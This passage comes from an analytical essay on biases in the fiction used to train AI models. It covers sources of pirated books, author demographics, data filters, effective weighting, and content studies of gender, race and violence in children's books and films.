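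AI labs that wanted recent books have bought them or taken them from pirate sites. In *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025), Reisner describes how Meta obtained millions of books from the pirate library Library Genesis (LibGen). Elkins quotes an internal Meta exchange that called books "actually more important than web data".

The authors' class action against Anthropic revealed a similar history. Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) explains that the settlement requires the company to destroy its copies of LibGen and a second pirate library, PiLiMi. On the podcast Media and the Machine, the publishing consultant Thad McIlroy said Anthropic had downloaded seven million books. According to the court's 2025 ruling, Anthropic also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The settlement covers only about half a million works,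 partly because only books with registered copyrights could qualify. The public list of those works is therefore a partial record of what Anthropic held, and it doesn't show which books any version of Claude was trained on.

A National Bureau of Economic Research study, summarized in The Week's *When bots write books*, found AI-generated text in about half of the books released in 2025 and available on Amazon, up from 23 percent in 2023. It was most common in popular genres such as romance. A developer who buys the latest novels to teach a model current norms will also be buying some text that earlier models wrote.

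### Who writes published fiction

Recent novels from large publishers are mostly by white authors. So and Wezerek (2020), in *Just How White Is the Book Industry?*, looked at widely held English-language fiction that major American houses published between 1950 and 2018. They and their assistants read biographies and interviews to establish each author's race, and left out authors whose race they could not agree on. White authors wrote 95 percent of the remaining 7,124 books. Among books published in 2018, the share was 89 percent, while non-Hispanic white people made up 60 percent of the US population that year.

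These are largely the same publishers that supplied the most books to Books3, so Books3's American fiction probably has a similar skew, although Reisner counted publishers and not authors' backgrounds. Penguin Random House later audited its list for 2019 to 2021 and found that about three-quarters of its contributors were white. That suggests a more varied list than So and Wezerek's, but the audit also covers nonfiction authors and illustrators, so the two figures don't show a change over time.

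Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018), in *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, found that women wrote around half of the novels in their sample in the mid-nineteenth century but only about a quarter by the mid-twentieth. Their share has since recovered. A corpus of Victorian novels may therefore have a higher proportion of female authors than a corpus from the 1950s, even if the novels express Victorian views about women.

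### Fan fiction, scripts and subtitles

Fan fiction, in which amateurs write new stories about existing characters, is free online in enormous quantities, and its writers are a different group from those published by Penguin Random House. The largest category on Archive of Our Own, one of the main sites, is romance between men. In 2023 the site's operators announced that they had asked Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose copies of the web supply much AI training data, to stop collecting its pages. In 2025 someone posted a dataset of 12.6 million works from the site, and the operators had to get it taken down. It is unknown how much fan fiction any leading model was trained on.

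Some fan fiction in these datasets is not labeled as such. E. L. James first posted *Fifty Shades of Grey* on a fan fiction site in about 2009, and Chang and colleagues found it in BookCorpus. BERT supplied the right name in 13 percent of the novel's passages, but scored close to zero on nearly every other novel in their test.

Film and television enter these datasets mostly as subtitles. In a 2024 article for *The Atlantic*, Reisner examined a dataset made from the website OpenSubtitles and found dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. Apple, Anthropic and Meta were among the companies that had used it. Subtitles record what people say but leave out most of what they do, which makes them an odd source of norms. The line "I'm so sorry" can appear without any indication of what the speaker did. Scripts include the action, but collections of them are much smaller.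 The Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus, which researchers often use, covers 617 films and also keeps only the dialogue.

### What filters remove

The filters that developers apply before pretraining affect some writers and genres more than others.

Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, studied C4, a cleaned copy of part of the web that Google made to train models. Google's filter discarded any page containing a word from a list of obscenities and sexual terms. It removed 42 percent of the pages that a classifier associated with African American English and 32 percent of those associated with Hispanic speakers, against about 6 percent for white American English. It also removed harmless pages about gay and lesbian people, such as websites about same-sex marriage (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025, *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*).

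Bandy and Vincent ran the same list on BookCorpus and found that about 984,000 sentences contained a listed word. That is only 1.3 percent of all sentences, but an average of 89 per file. A filter that discarded a whole book for one listed word would probably leave little adult fiction, and would remove novels containing a slur whether they presented it critically or approvingly.

To filter GPT-3's training data for quality, OpenAI trained a classifier to prefer web pages similar to text the company already trusted, including books and Wikipedia. Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and tested it on articles from American high school newspapers. It favored articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Among Pulitzer-winning works, it preferred nonfiction and novels to poetry and plays. OpenAI need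 not have intended these preferences, because a filter that selects for similarity will reproduce the skews of the text it was trained to prefer.

### Effective weight

Even a complete list of books would not reveal how much each one counted, because developers go over some sources several times and sample only part of others. A source's effective weight is its share of all the text that the model processes in training:

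effective weight = (tokens in the source × passes over it) ÷ total tokens processed

OpenAI published the figures for GPT-3's training data in 2020, and Rettberg and Wigers reproduce them. One collection of books, Books1, had 12 billion tokens, or 2.4 percent of the 499 billion in the five sources. The model processed 300 billion tokens in training. OpenAI went over the collection 1.9 times, so Books1 supplied 22.8 billion of those tokens. That is 7.6 percent, which OpenAI rounded to 8, and roughly three times the collection's share of the sources.

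A second collection, Books2, was more than four times as large as Books1, at 55 billion tokens. OpenAI used less than half of it (0.43 passes), and it made up the same 8 percent of the training data. On average, GPT-3 trained on a page of Books1 more than four times as often as a page of Books2.

OpenAI didn't say what was in Books1 or Books2. Reisner reports speculation that Books1 was Project Gutenberg, while Rettberg and Wigers mention both Gutenberg and BookCorpus as candidates for the two collections. OpenAI tripled the weight of Books1, which would have favored novels from before the Great Depression if it was Gutenberg, or self-published romance and fantasy if it was BookCorpus. EleutherAI documented its choices better. In the Pile, its 2020 collection that included Books3, it counted Project Gutenberg two and a half times and Books3 one and a half times, which shifted the balance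 toward older fiction.

Effective weight measures exposure rather than influence, since a second pass over a novel probably teaches a model less than the first.

### What laboratories do not disclose

The published list of GPT-3's training data included two unexplained collections of books, but it was still more informative than most later disclosures. Reisner noted in 2023 that Meta's paper on Llama 2 mentioned neither the Pile nor Books3. Rettberg and Wigers quote OpenAI's description of the data for its later o-series models, which refers to "diverse datasets", including public web data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers, any of which could contain fiction.

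The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish the titles of the novels they train on, the share of training text that is fiction, the number of passes over each source, or the detailed effects of their filters. Without this information, outsiders cannot calculate the effective weight of, say, Nigerian or nineteenth-century novels. The inventories of BookCorpus and Books3 describe datasets from 2020 and earlier, so they are not reliable evidence of what a 2026 model was trained on.

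Regulation has made training data only slightly more transparent. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains but not individual works, so a developer can comply without naming any novels.

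## Content analyses of children's books: gender and race

An inventory of a dataset shows who wrote its books, but finding out who appears in them requires reading them. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for children's books. Adults write and choose these books partly to show children how to behave, which also makes them attractive to people who want to teach AI social behavior, as the work with *Goofus and Gallant* illustrates. The studies below measured only the books, and none trained a model on them.

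### How researchers code a book

For *Sixty years of gender representation in children's books*, Casey, Novick and Lourenco (2021) found 6,580 titles in 67 online sources, such as bestseller lists, award lists and publishers' catalogs, and kept 3,280. They excluded 2,801 of the rest for having more than one central character, so that they could clearly code each book's hero as male or female. This rule leaves out stories about friends and siblings, where girls may be more common.

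A coder then records features of each book by following written instructions, and a second coder repeats some of the work without seeing the first one's answers. Casey and colleagues had 30 percent of their books coded twice, with reliability above 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Simple percentages of agreement can overstate reliability because coders sometimes agree by chance. If two-thirds of characters are male, and two coders guess at random in that proportion, they will agree 56 percent of the time.

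Coders can also agree because they share an assumption. In Sandra Boynton's *But Not the Hippopotamus*, a bear and a hare wear bow ties, and the text gives neither a gender. Two coders looking at the pictures might both record "male". *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), The Pudding's data journalism piece about animal characters, uses this example to explain why it relied on the text alone. It counted a character as female only if the book used words such as "she", "Mrs." or "sister".

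### Automated methods and their errors

In *What We Teach about Race and Gender*, Adukia, Eble and colleagues (2023) used software to code 162,872 pages because they estimated that coding them by hand would have taken more than 16,000 hours.

The simplest software counts pronouns and other gendered words, such as "queen" and "husband". This measures mentions rather than characters, so one king who appears on every page can outweigh five girls who appear once each. Older authors used "he" for people in general, which could inflate the male share in old books. Adukia and colleagues therefore counted first names separately and found a similar imbalance. Counting names also causes errors. For example, the software treats every Cameron as male because about 91 percent of Americans with that name are.

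Other methods look for associations between words. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, calculated so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. Researchers can then estimate a word's association with gender:

gender association = average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words

A positive result for "reading" would mean that the word is more strongly associated with "she" and "girl" than with "he" and "boy". Embeddings need a lot of text to be reliable, and picture books contain very little, so researchers sometimes use embeddings trained on other text, which brings in that text's associations.

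Embeddings and counts of words in the same sentence don't show who did what. In "the girl watched the boy climb", both "girl" and "boy" occur near "climb", but only the boy climbs. *Sexist textbooks* (2024), an analysis of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, also uses dependency parsing, in which software analyzes a sentence's grammar to match each verb to its subject. The software can still make mistakes when the grammar is complicated.

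Pictures are harder to analyze than text. Adukia and colleagues trained a face detector on 5,403 illustrated faces. In tests, 93 percent of what it marked as faces were faces, but it missed almost a quarter of the faces present. A second model predicted each face's race, gender and age. It was right about 90 percent of the time in tests, but it was trained on photographs, and most of the pictures in these books are drawings.

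To measure skin color, the software isolated the skin in each face, averaged its main colors and scored the result from 0 (darkest) to 100 (lightest). This method avoids guessing anyone's race, but it worked on only 81 percent of the detected faces, and it can mistake a brown bear for a person with brown skin.

### Male and female heroes

Weitzman, Eifler and colleagues (1972), in *Sex-Role Socialization in Picture Books for Preschool Children*, examined 18 recent winners and runners-up of the Caldecott Medal, the main American prize for picture-book illustration. They counted 261 pictures of males and 23 of females. Boys led and rescued others, while girls followed and served. Men had many jobs, but women appeared only as wives and mothers. The sample was small and limited to books recognized by one award, so it could not show whether children's books in general followed this pattern.

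*Gender in Twentieth-Century Children's Books* (McCabe, Fairchild and colleagues, 2011) used a much larger sample of 5,618 books published from 1900 to 2000. The books came from the Caldecott lists, the inexpensive Little Golden Books series and the Children's Catalog, a guide for librarians. Males appeared in titles nearly twice as often as females and were central characters 1.6 times as often. Females were not represented more often than males on any measure in any of the three sources.

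The imbalance did not shrink steadily. Fairchild said in a 2011 New College of Florida announcement that the books were most male-dominated from the 1930s to the 1960s. McCabe and colleagues connect the changes to periods of feminist activism and backlash. The timing fits that explanation, but much else changed in those decades, and counting characters cannot show what caused the changes.

By the 1990s there were about 1.2 male central characters for every female one, but female animals had not gained as girls and women had. Live Science reported figures of 23 percent for male central animal characters and 7.5 percent for female ones, with no sign of improvement since the 1970s. An undergraduate thesis, Black (2015), *A 21st Century Update of Gender Portrayal in Caldecott Winners*, found gains for female animals, but it covered a single prize, which yields only a few books a year.

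Casey and colleagues continued the count to 2020 and found 1.22 male protagonists per female one in the final decade, and 1.12 in the final five years. These averages hide much larger differences. The table shows the number of male protagonists per female protagonist across their whole sample. "Non-human" includes toys and vehicles as well as animals.

| Books | Human protagonist | Non-human protagonist |
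|---|---|---|
| By men | 2.95 | 4.19 |
| By women | 0.75 | 2.27 |
| Fiction | 0.95 | 3.09 |
| Nonfiction | 1.73 | 1.00 |

In children's fiction about people, male and female protagonists were roughly equal in number. Women who wrote about people chose female protagonists more often than male ones, but women who wrote about animals and objects chose males more than twice as often as females. The skew toward male protagonists in children's fiction therefore comes mainly from stories about animals and objects.

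Authors' gender also affects the total. Women wrote 64 percent of the books in this sample, and a corpus with more male authors would probably have more male heroes.

### Masculine and feminine words

Counting heroes doesn't measure the gender associations of the other words in a book. For *What might books be teaching young children about gender?*, Lewis, Borkenhagen and colleagues (2022) assembled 247 popular books for children aged five and under and asked 339 adults to rate 2,373 words from them, from 1 (very masculine) to 5 (very feminine). The average was 2.98, almost exactly neutral, but the words at either end followed familiar stereotypes. Words about affection, school and conversation tended to be rated as more feminine, and words about tools, transportation and professions as more masculine.

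Much of this result comes from outside the books. The adults supplied the ratings, and the researchers grouped the words by meaning with embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The books determined only which words were on the list and how often each appeared. The word "train" therefore makes a book's score more masculine even if a girl is driving the train.

Lewis and colleagues partly dealt with this by scoring the words for characters, such as "Amelia" and "mom", separately from the rest. Books with more female characters tended to have more feminine vocabulary, but the correlation was weak (0.27). A separate analysis of which words occur together in the books found that many of the books associated girls with reading and boys with math, and that they expressed gender stereotypes more strongly than adult fiction does.

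Lewis and colleagues also estimated from the language of book reviews that children mostly encounter stereotypes about their own gender, since families choose different books for girls and boys. A model trained on the whole collection would be exposed to both sets of stereotypes. The 247 books contain about 202,000 words in total, roughly as many as two adult novels, so they would have little effect in ordinary pretraining. The findings therefore matter more for developers who deliberately select children's books to teach a model values.

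### Race, skin color and gender in prizewinners

Adukia and colleagues analyzed 1,130 prizewinning books and runners-up from 1923 to 2019, including some nonfiction. The "Mainstream" group is the 495 books recognized by the Caldecott Medal or its counterpart for writing, the Newbery Medal. The other 635 books, the "Diversity" group, were recognized by at least one of 17 awards for books about particular groups, such as the Coretta Scott King Award for books by and about African Americans.

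| Average per book | Mainstream | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Female share of gendered words | 34% | 43% |
| Faces classified as female | 48% | 50% |
| Faces classified as white | 88% | 68% |
| Faces classified as Black | 2% | 13% |
| Famous people who are white | 92% | 59% |
| Famous people who are female | 15% | 22% |

In the Mainstream books, females make up almost half of the faces but only a third of the gendered words. Adukia and colleagues suggest that illustrators may be adding girls to the pictures without authors giving them much to do in the story.

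Measurement error could also narrow the apparent gap between males and females in the pictures, because random mistakes push any share toward 50 percent. If 34 percent of the faces were female and the software misclassified one face in five, it would report about 40 percent. To report 48 percent, it would have to misclassify 44 percent of them, which is close to the error rate of random guessing. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a tendency to mistake drawings of boys for girls might. Pictures are not part of the training data for a text-only language model, so the relevant figure there is 34 percent.

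In both groups of books, children have lighter skin than adults on average, and the researchers know of no biological reason for this. One possibility they mention is that illustrators use brightness to suggest innocence. Characters of the same apparent race also have lighter skin in the Mainstream books than in the Diversity books. The Mainstream books have changed slowly, and their mix of skin tones in the 2010s resembled that of the Diversity books in the 1970s.

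Newly published books have changed faster. Scientific American's *Are Children's Books Improving Representation?* reports that 8 percent of the books in a 2014 count had a nonwhite author, illustrator or compiler, against about 45 percent in 2022. (The Cooperative Children's Book Center figures given earlier, which cover only authors and illustrators, put 2022 at 40 percent.)

The center's latest figures, for 2025, also show that the number of books about a group can be higher or lower than the number by its members. More books were about Black people than by them, so at least 19 percent of the books about Black people had no Black creator. The reverse was true for both Asian and Latine people, and more than a third of the books by creators from each group had no significant character or subject from that group. A dataset that recorded only authors' backgrounds would be a poor guide to who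 appears in the stories, and one limited to books out of copyright would miss the recent changes.

### Why the bear is a "he"

The Pudding studied animals, the characters that had changed least, in about 300 popular picture books. The sample had around 30 books from each decade since 1950, plus some older classics. Among the more than 800 animals whose gender was recorded, 66.1 percent were "he" and 31.3 percent were "she". Of the thirteen kinds of animal that appeared in at least ten books, only birds, ducks and cats were more often female. The overall pattern had not changed over time, although the share of pigs that are female has grown since about 2000, with characters such as Olivia.

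The habit isn't confined to published authors. The Pudding asked more than 1,300 people to continue a story that began "And then the bear said, 'I must go to the river'", with the bear sometimes replaced by one of six other animals. Male pronouns were nearly three times as common as female ones, even though more women than men took part, and no animal was more often female. (Language models behave differently, mostly leaving such animals without a gender, according to a 2026 audit described in Seattle's Child.)

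A skew like this is easy to miss. Walsh, a co-author, told Seattle's Child that the stories had not felt so male-dominated when she and her colleague read them one at a time.

Books for the youngest children have more non-human heroes than books for older children, and Casey and colleagues found that they also have more male protagonists. A developer who picked picture books because they explain sharing clearly would probably end up with a more male-dominated corpus than one who picked novels for twelve-year-olds.

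### Who appears, what they do and what the story approves

In *Sex Role Socialization in Picture Books*, Williams, Vernon and colleagues (1987) repeated the 1972 study and found that the numbers of female and male characters had become more equal, but the characters still behaved according to traditional gender roles.

*Factors Influencing Parents' Preferences and Parents' Perceptions of Child Preferences of Picturebooks*, a more recent study, suggests a similar pattern. It found that newer picture books have more non-male leads and stay closer to children's everyday lives, while older ones are more magical and more often about boys. Adding newer books to a corpus would make its leads more balanced by gender, but a model trained on it might learn to associate boys with magical adventures and girls with everyday life.

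Characters' behavior is harder to code than their presence, but people can code it reliably. Davis (1984) coded 15 defined behaviors in 50 picture books intended to avoid stereotypes and 46 conventional ones, and coders agreed more than 90 percent of the time. Researchers can attempt this on a larger scale with software. In Brookings' *What award-winning children's books teach children about race and gender*, Adukia and her co-authors report that books more often describe females in terms of appearance and family, and males in terms of competence and business.

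None of this shows whether a story presents a behavior as good or bad. Lewis and colleagues' list of the most feminine books includes Kevin Henkes's *Chrysanthemum*, in which classmates ridicule a girl's name until a teacher reveals that her own name is similar. The story clearly presents the ridicule as wrong, but the book's score depends on words like "flower" and "mother". *Curious George* is among the most masculine books. George repeatedly gets into trouble and ends up happily in a zoo, and readers could disagree about whether the book presents mischief as acceptable.

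Measuring a passage's emotional tone does not solve the problem. The Brookings article reports that Black characters, and Black women in particular, still tend to appear in more negative passages than white characters do. Some of those passages may be demeaning and others may describe segregation in order to condemn it, but a program that counts unhappy words will score both kinds the same way.

Researchers have come closest to measuring approval by asking readers. In a 2004 study that Lewis and colleagues describe, college students each read a children's book and answered 72 questions about it, including whether it presented female characters as the natural servants of male ones. The students found inequality even in books reputed to be nonsexist. But the study covered only 20 books, and the answers depend on how college students interpret them.

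Protagonist-based labelling treats whatever heroes do as right, so the groups that appear most often as heroes also provide the most examples of good conduct. If two-thirds of the heroes are male, then two-thirds of those examples come from males, whatever the authors intended.

### How the choice of books changes the answer

The number of males per female varies widely between studies:

| Study | Books | What it counted | Males per female |
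|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman and colleagues | 18 Caldecott books | Pictures | 11.3 |
| McCabe and colleagues | 5,618 from three sources | Central characters | 1.6 |
| Casey and colleagues | Wide online search, last decade | Sole protagonists | 1.2 |
| Lewis and colleagues | 247 popular books | Main characters with a stated gender | 2.0 |
| Adukia and colleagues | 495 Mainstream prizewinners | Gendered words | 1.9 |
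| The Pudding | About 300 popular books | Animal characters | 2.1 |

The results vary partly because the studies count different things and partly because they choose different books. Studies of popular books may find more males than Casey and colleagues did partly because families keep buying old favorites. Newly published books can approach gender parity long before the books children actually read.

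According to Florida State University (2011), Little Golden Books were the most unbalanced of the three sources in the McCabe study. Prize selections have their own bias. Gill (2020) points out that winners of the British Carnegie and Greenaway medals show what librarians thought best, which may not match what most adults believed. Ms. Magazine questioned how representative even a sample of 5,618 books could be when American publishers issued 21,878 children's books in 2009 alone.

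Adukia and colleagues' figures for prizewinning books in Seattle's public libraries imply that the Diversity group made up 75 percent of the titles, about 60 percent of the copies, and 39 percent of the checkouts from 2005 to 2017. A training corpus that included each title once would therefore be more diverse than what Seattle's children borrowed. If developers gave popular books extra training passes, as they do with some sources, the Mainstream books' share would rise.

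### What would count as fair

Some people doubt that these counts matter. Redeemed Reader's *Sex, Cats, and Stereotypes*, a blog post about the McCabe study, responds to the finding that male bunnies outnumber female ones with "Scary stuff." The serious objection behind the joke is that an imbalance among rabbits needs fixing only if it affects somebody. *Boys Write About Boys* (2021), a study of gender in children's reading, acknowledges a lack of direct causal evidence on whether gendered language creates stereotypes or only reflects them. Casey and colleagues reply that children who read about characters who defy stereotypes have gone on to endorse those stereotypes less. However, that evidence concerns individual books and doesn't show how much harm a ratio of 1.2 to 1 does.

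Families choose books partly by preference, but their choices also depend on what is available and what it costs. In the purchase data that Adukia and colleagues studied, people with daughters bought books with slightly more female words than people without children did, and Black buyers chose books with darker-skinned characters. However, Diversity books cost 22 percent more than Mainstream ones on average, and publishers have a financial reason to serve the largest group of buyers first.

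People who agree that representation matters still need a baseline to judge it against, and they tend to apply baselines selectively. For example, adults make up a larger share of the faces in these books than of the US population, but few critics campaign for more children. Adukia and colleagues say that the "optimal" level of representation is a normative question beyond their paper.

One argument for balance in children's books is that children need to see people like themselves, a need with no obvious equivalent for a language model. A model could still pass a skew on to the children who read its stories, so the concern is the effect on its users.

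A baseline is especially hard to choose for occupations, because no single ratio of characters can represent both who does a job and who people think should be allowed to do it. *Children's Perceptions of Gender as Studied Through Pronoun Use*, a dissertation, compared Caldecott books with labor statistics and with children's own views, and found that the children accepted equality more readily than the books or the job market reflected it. A picture book in which half the firefighters are women would misinform readers about who fights fires in the United States (a descriptive norm), but it might accurately convey who most Americans think should be allowed to (an injunctive norm).

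## Content analyses of children's and popular film: gender and violence

Most films made for children contain violence, and the heroes commit much of it. That makes film an awkward source for any system that treats whatever heroes do as right. Researchers have counted violent acts on screen for decades, mainly because they worried about child viewers. Some also recorded who acted, against whom and with what result, so their counts can be used to work out which acts a labelling rule would approve.

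### Killing in films for children

Yokota and Thompson (2000), in *Violence in G-Rated Animated Films*, reviewed 74 animated features released in cinemas between 1937 and 1999. All were rated G, the American film industry's label for films it considers suitable for general audiences. They counted an act as violent if a character intentionally made physical contact that could injure someone. This definition includes slapstick and murder, but not accidents or earthquakes. Every film contained violence, with an average of 9.5 minutes and a range from six seconds in *My Neighbor Totoro* to 24 minutes in *Quest for Camelot*.

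Good characters took part in violence in all but two of the films, but they seldom started it. Bad characters began 122 of their 165 fights with good or neutral characters, and in 33 of the other 43, somebody had provoked the character who struck first. Bad characters also suffered 44 of the 62 fatal injuries. Of the 55 main villains, 26 were dead or presumed dead by the end, and good or neutral characters had killed 20 of those. Yokota and Thompson found only one film, *Balto*, in which the main character resolves the conflict with the antagonist without violence.

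The tone of similar attacks also differed depending on who committed them. When good characters attacked someone who did not fight back, the tone was light in 72 percent of incidents and dark in 9 percent, compared with 27 percent and 51 percent for bad characters. Tone is a subjective judgment, and one researcher coded all the films while the other checked ten, but the difference is large.

*CARTOONS KILL* (Colman, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2014) compared 45 of the highest-grossing children's animated films with 90 popular adult dramas from the same years. The researchers timed the first on-screen death of an important character (a main character, a friend or relative of one, or the main villain). Such a death occurred in two-thirds of the children's films and half of the dramas. Allowing for running time, the risk at any given moment was about 2.5 times as high in the children's films,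 with a plausible range of 1.3 to 4.9.

Colman and colleagues' paper is partly a joke (it gives its setting as the researchers' television screens, "with and without popcorn"), but it uses survival analysis, a standard medical method. The jokes matter less than the choice of comparison films. The researchers excluded action and adventure films from the adult group because children also watch them, and this probably removed many of the deadliest films. They also stopped counting at the first death in each film, so the adult dramas may have had more deaths in total than the children's films.

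A death on screen does not necessarily teach anything bad, either. *This is the End*, a study of death in popular movies, describes analyses that reached more optimistic conclusions about Disney and Pixar films. In those films, both good and bad characters die, and their loved ones grieve realistically.

The largest study of film violence, by Fotouhi, Tohidi and colleagues, searched only the dialogue of 166,534 English-language films from 1970 to 2020 for the verbs "kill" and "murder". According to Gardiner, in *New Study Finds That Violent Language in Films Has Increased*, they counted active statements such as "She killed X" but not passives, denials or questions, and they ignored words such as "shoot" and "stab". By this test, about 7 percent of the films contained murderous language, which became more common over time in crime films and in other genres.

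The researchers meant this as a conservative estimate, and it must miss a lot. Ohio State's *A rising trend of ‘murderous verbs’ in movies over 50 years* (2025) explains that the dialogue came from subtitles, and characters often kill without mentioning it. In *Finding Nemo*, for example, a barracuda with no lines eats Nemo's mother four minutes into the film.

### Whether the story approves

Counts of deaths and verbs measure what films depict, but the National Television Violence Study came closer to measuring what stories endorse because its coders recorded the context of violence, including whether anyone punished the perpetrator. American researchers carried out the study in the 1990s with money from the cable industry. It covered about 10,000 programs over three years and defined violence as physical force, or a credible threat of it, intended to harm a living being.

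The first year's report, *National Television Violence Study, Volume 1* (1997), found that most violent scenes showed no punishment (73 percent, according to UCSB Department of Communication's *UCSB Researchers Help Change the Way Television Violence is Viewed*). By the end of a program, however, bad characters were punished 62 percent of the time and good characters only 15 percent. Only 4 percent of violent programs had an anti-violence theme.

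Admired characters commit much of this violence. Kunkel (2007), in *The Effects of Television Violence on Children*, told the US Senate that attractive characters committed more than a third of it, and that more than two-thirds of their violence brought no sign of punishment. Kunkel, who helped lead the study, said later research had produced similar results. Television has changed since 2007, so these rates may not describe what streaming services show now.

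Hwang (2001), in *Violence on American Television*, used the third year's data to compare 4,731 violent interactions by purely good characters with 7,200 by purely bad ones, excluding neutral and mixed characters. An interaction here means one perpetrator using one type of act against one target.

| | Good characters | Bad characters |
|---|---|---|
| Violence presented as justified | 64.1% | 5.2% |
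| Violence done to protect life | 56.9% | 6.0% |
| Some punishment in the scene | 41.4% | 38.9% |
| Some reward in the scene | 36.0% | 35.3% |
| Perpetrator is white (humans only) | 77.0% | 71.0% |
| Perpetrator is in the police, military or government | 20.0% | 9.2% |

The two groups differ sharply in justification but hardly at all in punishment within the scene. The difference in punishment may be small partly because the study defined it broadly, counting a friend telling the hero "you shouldn't have done that" as well as a third party using force to stop a villain.

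The last two rows show whose violence these programs tended to present favorably. The differences were larger in prime time, where 80.8 percent of the good perpetrators were white, against 66.8 percent of the bad ones, and 39.3 percent worked in law enforcement or another government role, against 11.3 percent. If a system used these programs to learn when force is acceptable, many of its examples would come from white characters and police officers, even if no character said that the police may use force.

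The coders who decided whether the plot presented an act as morally correct were undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and they had norms of their own. They agreed closely with one another (0.91), but viewers with a different experience of the police might have judged some of the same scenes differently.

The researchers were especially worried about cartoons. Education Week (1998) reports that they considered violence most likely to encourage aggression in children when an attractive character commits it, it seems justified, it goes unpunished, and the victim suffers little harm. Much the same features would lead a machine to infer that a story presents an act as acceptable.

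### Labelling a superhero's acts

For *Violence Depicted in Superhero-Based Films Stratified by Protagonist/Antagonist and Gender* (Muller, Moroco and colleagues, 2020), five reviewers each watched ten of the highest-grossing superhero films of 2015 and 2016 and counted violent acts by the major characters. Protagonists committed 22.7 violent acts per hour and antagonists 17.5.

The superheroes' higher total doesn't mean that each was more violent than a supervillain, though newspaper readers could easily conclude that. The films had 66 major protagonists and 44 major antagonists, so each protagonist averaged about 3.4 violent acts per hour and each antagonist about 4.0. These averages are rough because some characters are groups, such as an army. Hwang found that good characters on television committed less violence in total than bad ones, at 1.83 interactions per hour against 2.78.

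Protagonist-based labelling, which goes only by who did the act, would label the most common serious acts in these films as follows.

| Act | By protagonists, per hour | By antagonists, per hour | Share marked as approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 9.4 | 5.5 | 63% |
| Using a lethal weapon | 6.0 | 5.5 | 52% |
| Bullying, intimidation or torture | 1.3 | 2.2 | 37% |
| Destroying property | 1.8 | 1.7 | 51% |
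| Murder | 1.6 | 0.9 | 64% |
| Mass murder | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |

A learner that followed the majority label for each type of act would approve of everything in the table, including mass murder, except bullying, intimidation and torture. But most of these majorities are slim, and fighting is the only act for which Muller and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two sides. For the other acts, the label mostly reflects who committed the act. If the learner also saw the characters' names, it could learn that using a lethal weapon is acceptable for Captain America but not for Ultron.

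Even the labels "protagonist" and "antagonist" are unreliable. Muller and colleagues classed Iron Man and Black Widow as protagonists in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) but as antagonists in *Captain America: Civil War* (2016), in which two teams of heroes fight each other. They classed Scarlet Witch as an antagonist in the first film and a protagonist in the second. If a dataset used these labels to separate good conduct from bad, the same act by Iron Man would count as good in one film and bad in the other.

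Another rule would judge an act by its consequences, counting it as disapproved if the perpetrator is punished by the end of the story and approved otherwise. Muller and colleagues did not record punishments, so the calculation below uses the rates from the television study, 15 percent for good characters and 62 percent for bad ones. It assumes these rates apply equally to every act in the superhero films, so it is only an illustration.

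approved acts per hour = 22.7 × (1 − 0.15) + 17.5 × (1 − 0.62) = 19.3 + 6.7 = 25.9

The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding. A third rule would approve only acts that the story presents as justified. The three rules compare as follows, using Hwang's rates of 64.1 and 5.2 percent.

| Rule | Heroes' acts approved, per hour | Villains' acts approved, per hour | Share of all acts approved |
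|---|---|---|---|
| A hero did it | 22.7 | 0 | 56% |
| Nobody punished it by the end | 19.3 | 6.7 | 65% |
| The story presents it as justified | 14.6 | 0.9 | 38% |

The consequence rule permits the most violence because it permits every unpunished act, including those of villains who are never punished. Judging each act only by whether its scene includes punishment would be worse, since the television study found that violent scenes included punishment about as often for good characters as for bad ones. Permitting only rewarded acts would not help either, because good and bad characters' violence was about equally likely to occur in scenes with rewards.

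A system that judges characters by the consequences they suffer can also condemn the wrong person, as with Cordelia in *King Lear*. UCLA Health's *PG-13 Films Not Safe for Kids, UCLA Researchers Say* describes a study of popular films from 1999 and 2000, nearly 90 percent of which contained violence. The researchers thought only one, *Pay It Forward*, would show young viewers how horrific violence can be. Its young hero is stabbed to death, and a system that judges by consequences could count his death against him.

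The justification rule comes closest to what most people mean by a story's norms. Applying it suggests that protagonist-based labelling would approve about eight violent acts an hour that the films do not present as right. But that number depends heavily on the borrowed rate. Hwang cites an earlier study by Potter and Ware that found prime-time television presented 97 percent of heroes' violent acts as justified. With that rate for the heroes, the justification rule would approve 57 percent of all acts, almost the same as protagonist-based labelling. The rate for superhero films could be closer to either the borrowed rate or Potter and Ware's.

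Applying the rule also requires a person or system that can already tell whether a plot presents an act as justified. The cruder rules are appealing partly because counting heroes or punishments is much easier to automate.

Protagonist-based labelling works better for indirect aggression, such as gossip, rumor-spreading and social exclusion. Coyne and Whitehead (2008), in *Indirect Aggression in Animated Disney Films*, counted 9.23 such acts per hour. Bad characters were more likely to commit them, and the films were more likely to present them as unjustified, so labels based on the hero's behavior tend to match the films' moral judgments. A system trained on Disney heroes might therefore learn that excluding people is wrong but hitting them is acceptable. Coyne and Whitehead also found that upper-class characters were more likely to commit these acts than middle- or lower-class ones, so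 the system might also learn to associate indirect aggression with the upper class.

### Who gets the lines

The linguists Carmen Fought and Karen Eisenhauer counted the words that male and female characters speak in Disney's princess films. Eisenhauer told dscout that they left out the songs because lyrics do not represent everyday speech as dialogue does. The percentages below appear in *Silenced Princesses?*, The Mary Sue's *Linguists Analyze Every Disney Princess Movie, to Somewhat Depressing Results* and the Sun Journal.

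| Film | Female share of dialogue |
|---|---|
| *Snow White* (1937) | about 50% |
| *Cinderella* (1950) | 60% |
| *Sleeping Beauty* (1959) | 71% |
| *The Little Mermaid* (1989) | 32% |
| *Beauty and the Beast* (1991) | 29% |
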